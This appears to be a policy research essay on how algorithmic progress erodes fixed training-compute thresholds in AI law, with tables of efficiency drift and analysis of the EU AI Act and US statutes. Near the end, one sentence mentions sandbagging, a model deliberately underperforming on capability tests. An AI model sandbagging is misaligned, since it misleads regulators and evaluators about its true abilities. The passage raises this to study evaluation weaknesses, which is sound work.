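All of these checks assume that the analyst knows each model's training compute, which is true less and less often for closed frontier models. The data behind Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis include a table of models whose time horizons METR measured. Only three of the twelve closed models from 2025 in that table have a numerical compute estimate: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The entry for o3 is blank, and the entry for Claude Opus 4.5 gives only a lower bound of 10^25 FLOP. All five open-weight models from the same year have a numerical estimate.

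The three estimates are rough too. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, within a tenfold range. Its figure for Grok 4 is a compromise between assuming that reinforcement learning added 10% to pre-training compute and assuming that it added 100%.

These data end in December 2025, so they include no models from 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 report on acceleration does not fill this gap, because it fits capability only against time. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which suggests that the problem extends to the newest models.

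Filling in missing compute figures from benchmark scores would make matters worse. Epoch AI's notes give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, both inferred from benchmark scores. This method calculates how much compute a model on the fitted line would need to reach the same score, so it puts the model on the line by construction. Any gain in efficiency is then counted as compute that was never used, and adding enough of these models to a fit would hide algorithmic progress. The estimates are useful as guesses about the two models, but not as data for this purpose.

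Compute estimates based on hardware use or training cost avoid the circularity, but both need a disclosure to start from. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It started from the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reported, assumed a utilization rate for the chips, and made an allowance for post-training. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it started from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that training cost "a few $10M's".

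A lower bound on training compute does little by itself to locate a model on the compute axis. If Claude Opus 4.5 used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its compute is uncertain by a factor of 50. At the average Llama slope, that range corresponds to 0.66 units of capability, more than the frontier gains in a year, so we can't tell whether the model is above or below an older line.

An analyst can extend these fits to 2026 by using only open-weight models. Their compute figures are much better than those for closed models, but their developers may distill more and train smaller models, and the fit doesn't directly measure the frontier. Fitting capability against time covers the frontier but doesn't separate the effects of compute and efficiency.

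## What does this mean for a fixed FLOP threshold?

As training methods improve, the capability that can be reached at a fixed FLOP threshold rises every year. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched a few years later by one trained with far less compute, and the newer model may fall outside the law. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but it would also cover many small developers. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the law is meant to cover a fixed level of capability or the most advanced models of the day.

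### The drift in numbers

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C FLOP takes C / g^t after t years. The next table applies this formula and the conversion to effective compute, starting from 10^25 FLOP. It uses a threefold yearly rate, close to the estimates of average progress, and a sixfold rate, the main Rosetta Stone estimate for the most capable models.

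| Years later | Compute for the original capability, at 3-fold | The same, at 6-fold | Effective compute of a new 10^25 FLOP model, at 3-fold | The same, at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

After three years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is as capable as one trained with the original recipe and 27 or 216 times as much compute. At the average Llama slope, a factor of 27 adds 0.55 units on the Rosetta Stone scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and a factor of 216 adds 0.90 units, about the gap between GPT-4 and o3.

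Scher's 60-fold annual rate shouldn't be extrapolated in the same way, because it describes how fast the lowest compute needed for a capability falls soon after the capability appears, and the fall then slows. At that rate, the original capability would need only 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, about five times the compute of the largest models in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments. In the invented example where average efficiency triples each year, the lowest compute falls 280-fold in three years. The most efficient developer would then need 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the original capability, a tenth of what a typical developer would need.

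Scale-dependent gains also complicate the forecast. Suppose that the yearly multiplier is 3 at 10^25 FLOP but shrinks by a fifth for every tenfold reduction in compute. As the compute requirement falls, each year's improvements reduce it by a smaller factor. The factors are about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4, so after three years the requirement is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, instead of the 3.7 × 10^23 that a constant multiplier would give. Gains from better data may work the other way, since they seem to be largest for small models. Regulators should therefore treat the table's entries as rough estimates of the drift rather than measurements.

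### Who the threshold covers

A fixed threshold gradually covers a different set of models for three reasons, and only two of them involve algorithmic progress.

As algorithms improve, capable models can be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold. DeepSeek-V2, which beat the previous year's GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, used about a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated compute, well under the EU threshold, to reach a level on the Artificial Analysis index that Grok 4 had been the first to reach about three months earlier. One index can exaggerate how close two models are, but a regulator looking only at compute would have put these two in different classes.

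Models trained at the threshold become more capable over time. If a developer trains a new model every year with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, its legal status stays the same, although its later models can do things its earlier ones could not. The threshold therefore becomes less likely to burden a harmless model, if "harmless" means below a fixed level of capability.

More models cross the threshold as budgets grow. GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, was the first model above the 10^25 threshold. By September 2025, the largest run known to Epoch AI had used 50 times the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the following months. More models would cross the threshold even if training recipes never improved, because developers spend more and each euro buys more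 operations.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same drift from the developers' side. They define a performance function

p = f_a( f_h(i) )

where i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The *access effect* is that a given performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance each year.

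An improvement in f_a changes what a 10^25 FLOP model can do, while an improvement in f_h changes only who can afford to train one. The European Commission estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If a run costs €30 million today and the operations a euro buys double every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for machine learning chips, a 10^25 FLOP run will cost about €11 million in three years. Matching the original model will cost about €390,000 if algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, or €49,000 if it grows sixfold each year.

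### Does the threshold still catch the most dangerous models?

Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers who invest most will usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. An algorithmic advance that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets a large company build a better one, so all developers improve but their order stays the same. If the worst risks come from capabilities nobody has seen before, overseeing the largest training runs addresses those risks first, and the drift does little harm.

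The argument starts from three simplifying assumptions: investment stays constant, every developer gets the same improvements, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. Dropping the first two strengthens the argument, because leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Dropping the third weakens it, because others can get the capability without training anything if a company publishes its model's parameters or a thief steals them.

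A fixed FLOP threshold is also less useful when performance has a ceiling. Handwritten digit recognition passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, better methods mainly helped developers who were behind. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, the leading developer soon gains nothing from more compute, while smaller developers keep catching up. A threshold on the largest runs would then single out models that are no more dangerous at that task than many models below it.

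Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue on similar grounds for using compute in law. They say compute is easy to estimate in advance and to check, and hard to game because a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. They accept that it is an even rougher proxy for risk than for capability.

They also sort thresholds relative to the frontier, which in 2024 they put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond the frontier, while the EU's 10^25 also covered models at the frontier. They considered a threshold of 10^24 to 10^25 very cautious, with a large margin of safety but the biggest chance of burdening harmless models. By September 2025, the largest known run had reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's unchanged threshold had become very cautious by this standard.

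That margin has a use that is easy to miss, because it determines how long a new capability stays above the threshold. If a capability first appears in a model trained with F FLOP, the compute needed for it falls to a fixed threshold T after

years = ln( F / T ) / ln( g )

For F = 5 × 10^26 and T = 10^25 FLOP, the ratio is 50. The compute needed to reach the capability stays above the threshold for 3.6 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold per year, and for 2.2 years if it improves sixfold. For the most efficient follower in the invented example, the period is only about a year and a half. GPT-4 used only about twice the threshold, so at the same rates, the compute needed to match its capabilities would have dropped below 10^25 FLOP within five to eight months.

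Pilz and colleagues see the interval between a capability's discovery and wide access to it as the time governments and leading companies have to prepare. For example, they suggest that companies use their strongest models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But some capabilities may favour the attacker. A model that can design a toxic agent can't necessarily find a cure for it, so the eventual spread of such capabilities matters as much as their first appearance.

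### When absolute capability is what matters

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the opposite concern in *The Closing Window*. A model that could directly cause a catastrophe, or substantially help to build a model that could, is just as dangerous when it is no longer the most advanced. If 10^25 FLOP is enough to train such a model today and 10^23 is enough later, a rule that still applies only above 10^25 has failed, however well it covers the frontier.

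The rule Barnett has in mind is much stricter than any current law. It would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and have rival states verify each other's compliance. The rule works only if training a dangerous model requires a large, monitored cluster and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Governments would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and eventually dangerous training runs would fit on clusters too small to monitor.

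Barnett therefore wants the agreement to restrict research into more efficient training as well. Barnett thinks that without such a restriction, governments could not hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Continued algorithmic progress is one of the ways governments could lose control that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

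In the limiting case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, or about 10^22 in a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take only 10^22 after 6.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or after 3.9 years if it improved sixfold. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, but future chips will be faster. The larger uncertainty is whether efficiency at that scale can improve another thousandfold. The range Barnett cites, 3-fold to 60-fold a year, doesn't settle this, because those estimates cover short periods or different quantities.

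The two positions are closer than they look. Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they expect dangerous capabilities to spread. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because society may also learn to cope with a given capability. For example, a model with fixed hacking ability would become less dangerous each year if defences against cyberattacks kept improving. Barnett's argument is strongest for harms against which defences improve slowly or not at all.

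Missing a model also has different consequences under the two kinds of law. Under a disclosure law, the regulator can still ask for the missing evaluation and report. Under a prohibition, the dangerous model already exists, and Barnett points out that no one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A drifting threshold is therefore manageable under a disclosure law but could make a prohibition fail.

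### The thresholds in current law

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes changes up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold for the AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement started on 2 August 2026.

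The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the law allows for both errors. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It may consider criteria such as the model's measured capabilities and number of users. The Commission could use this second route for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

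Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without reopening the whole law. The article does not state whether algorithmic improvements should raise or lower the threshold.

How the threshold should change depends on its aim. To keep it at a fixed capability, the Commission would have to divide it by the efficiency gain. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and under the article, thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". If better methods help every developer equally, they raise both the frontier and the models behind it, and the compute gap between the two stays the same. Algorithmic progress then gives no reason to move the threshold,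 but growth in the largest training runs gives a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler read the definition this way and conclude that the threshold should move with the frontier.

They also suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency comes from a misunderstanding. Cheaper operations let more companies train above the threshold, but they don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. Hardware efficiency is relevant only if the Commission wants to limit the number of companies that have to comply.

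Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

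The American thresholds are higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 operations.

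Both follow Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first real example of a compute threshold and notes that President Trump revoked it upon entering office. In 2023, probably no existing model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would have passed that threshold within about a year of GPT-4.

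### Moving the number

Legislatures could address the first effect, capable models dropping out of scope, by lowering the threshold on a schedule, such as dividing it by three every year. They would need an estimate of the efficiency multiplier, and each interested party could find a study to support its preferred figure. If lawmakers assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. It would be eight times too low if the two rates were reversed.

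A falling threshold also covers models that no one is worried about. If it fell threefold each year, after three years it would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that is now far behind. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying each year's number only to models released that year. Even then, a new model with a poor recipe would count the same as one with an excellent recipe. Far more companies and universities could afford a run at the lowered threshold than could afford 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress is therefore also an argument for raising the threshold, since it extends serious capabilities, and the duties that go with them, to developers with few resources.

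Raising the threshold would limit the growing number of covered models, but it would also exempt more capable ones. The regulator would have to establish that models between the old and new thresholds are safe enough to exempt. That depends on the models' capabilities, so the regulator can't determine it from training compute. Developers of these models would argue that they pose little risk, and larger competitors might object to being the only ones still regulated.

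If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption might no longer cover GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but might still cover the older and weaker GPT-4.5. The American laws already carry this risk. A regulator with access to OpenAI's records could determine GPT-5's training compute, but that would probably not remove the mismatch.

A threshold defined relative to the frontier would rise automatically. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the highest training compute used for any model, or to a tenth of that amount. Such a threshold keeps the number of covered models fairly steady as compute budgets grow. It suits a law meant to cover the most advanced models, provided those models are also among the largest.

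A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run needs a reliable figure for that run. If GPT-4.5 used the roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP that Mertens and colleagues assumed, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 4 × 10^26 in 2025. If Epoch AI's largest estimate was right, it would have been 5 × 10^25. Regulators can demand the true figure from companies in their own jurisdiction, though perhaps not from others. A single wasteful run could also raise the threshold and release everyone else from their duties. Tying the threshold to a lower-ranked run, such as the fifth-largest, would reduce that problem. Developers would still object that they can't know whether the rule will apply to a run when they plan it, because a competitor might move the threshold before they finish.

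The rules can be compared by how long each would cover a capability that first appears in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold itself changes by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes

years = ln( F / T ) / ln( g × h )

where h is 1 for a fixed threshold, 5 for one that rises with the largest runs and 1/3 for one that falls threefold.

| Threshold | Years until the capability drops below it, at 3-fold progress | At 6-fold progress |
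|---|---|---|
| 10^25, falling threefold a year | never | 5.6 |
| 10^25, fixed | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10^26, fixed | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| A tenth of the largest run, rising fivefold a year | 0.9 | 0.7 |

These periods are for typical recipes, and the most efficient followers would take less time. The differences between the rules are still large. Under a frontier-relative threshold, a capability that needed the world's largest training run could fall outside the law within a year, because the threshold rises while the required compute falls. That is acceptable if the law is meant to give regulators an early look at new capabilities, but it leaves very little time if the law is meant to control who has them.

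The Commission has mentioned adding thresholds, so it could keep notification at 10^25 FLOP and reserve more burdensome duties for a higher one. In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues propose adjusting thresholds through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. These reviews would let the Commission correct a wrong estimate of progress before the error compounds for several years.

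None of these adjustments accounts for capability gains that training compute doesn't capture. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors think periodic updates could be enough if algorithmic progress in pre-training were the only change. They consider such updates insufficient because nobody knows how much capability reasoning training, distillation and other uses of compute each add. Connecting a model to software tools or a web browser also makes it more capable, without using any training compute.

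In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much and measuring it each time a developer modified a model seemed impractical. The growth of reasoning training has since weakened that advice. They also suggested a roughly tenfold safety buffer for future improvements after pre-training, but by Ho and Berg's central estimate, reasoning models alone used it up. The AI Act's broader count, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, now looks like the better choice, though it gives regulators more to verify.

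### Effective compute as a trigger

In principle, a threshold set in effective compute would correct for algorithmic progress, so a capable model would not fall below it merely because its developer had found better methods.

AI companies have used effective compute in their own safety policies. Heim and Koessler cite early policies from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's called for new safety evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's after a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised their policies, so these figures may no longer apply.

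A trigger of this kind is much less sensitive than a permanent threshold to errors in estimated efficiency growth. Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold a year. If its efficiency triples each year, its effective compute grows 15-fold and reaches a fourfold trigger after about six months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, it reaches the trigger after about five months. Under the same uncertainty, a threshold stated in 2023 effective compute would be off by a factor of eight after three years. The company can also measure the efficiency multiplier, since it has both the old training recipe and the new one.

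Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in law for now, because researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when to measure it. Test loss is easy to measure but a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Benchmark scores are more relevant but depend on prompting, tools and post-training. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, but it can calculate effective compute only afterwards, once the model's performance is known. To check a company's multiplier, regulators would also have to examine its most valuable trade secrets.

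The choice of measure would decide many disputes in advance. A developer that wanted to stay under the threshold could pick a benchmark on which its recipe showed little improvement, and a regulator could pick one on which the recipe showed a lot. If both agreed to calculate the multiplier from the model's capabilities, as in the circular fits discussed earlier, effective compute would become a capability test result expressed in FLOP. It would then be simpler to set the threshold on the test itself.

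### Compute first, capability tests second

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only to identify which models need further scrutiny. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions could apply from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion and adds that the law needs a mechanism for updating the threshold.

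This changes how much each kind of error matters. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for an evaluation and then avoids the heavier duties, but if a dangerous model stays below, nobody tests it. A first filter should therefore be low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it, even if many of the models it covers turn out to be harmless. This is an argument against raising the EU's threshold, at least for the duty to notify. It also reduces the need for an exact efficiency multiplier, because a threshold set with a wide margin can be wrong by a factor of three and still include the dangerous models.

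But capability tests can't correct a filter that misses a model, so the law also needs a way to reach models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them. To use that power well, regulators would have to test prominent low-compute models themselves or rely on researchers who do. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, since anyone can run them, but a closed model trained with little compute might go unnoticed until it had many users.

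Some dangerous models may need so little compute that no general threshold would include them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Specialised biological tools like this could help someone design a weapon. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit such tools, because scaling laws in biology are poorly established and far more developers could afford to train them.

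The tests are open to dispute. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or more time might reveal it. Developers can choose favourable benchmarks. They might also make a model underperform deliberately, or the model might do so on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators may lack the expertise to detect these problems, and Heim and Koessler found no mature industry of independent testers in 2024. A training compute figure is less informative but much easier to audit, which is a reason to keep it as the first step.

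Testing also comes after training. This delay matters little for a disclosure law, as long as developers test the model before they release or widely use it. But testing comes too late for the prohibition that Barnett describes, which is meant to stop anyone from creating the model. Such a rule has to rely on something measurable before training, and compute is the obvious candidate. Regulators would then need either an accurate efficiency multiplier or a threshold far below the level at which anyone expects danger.
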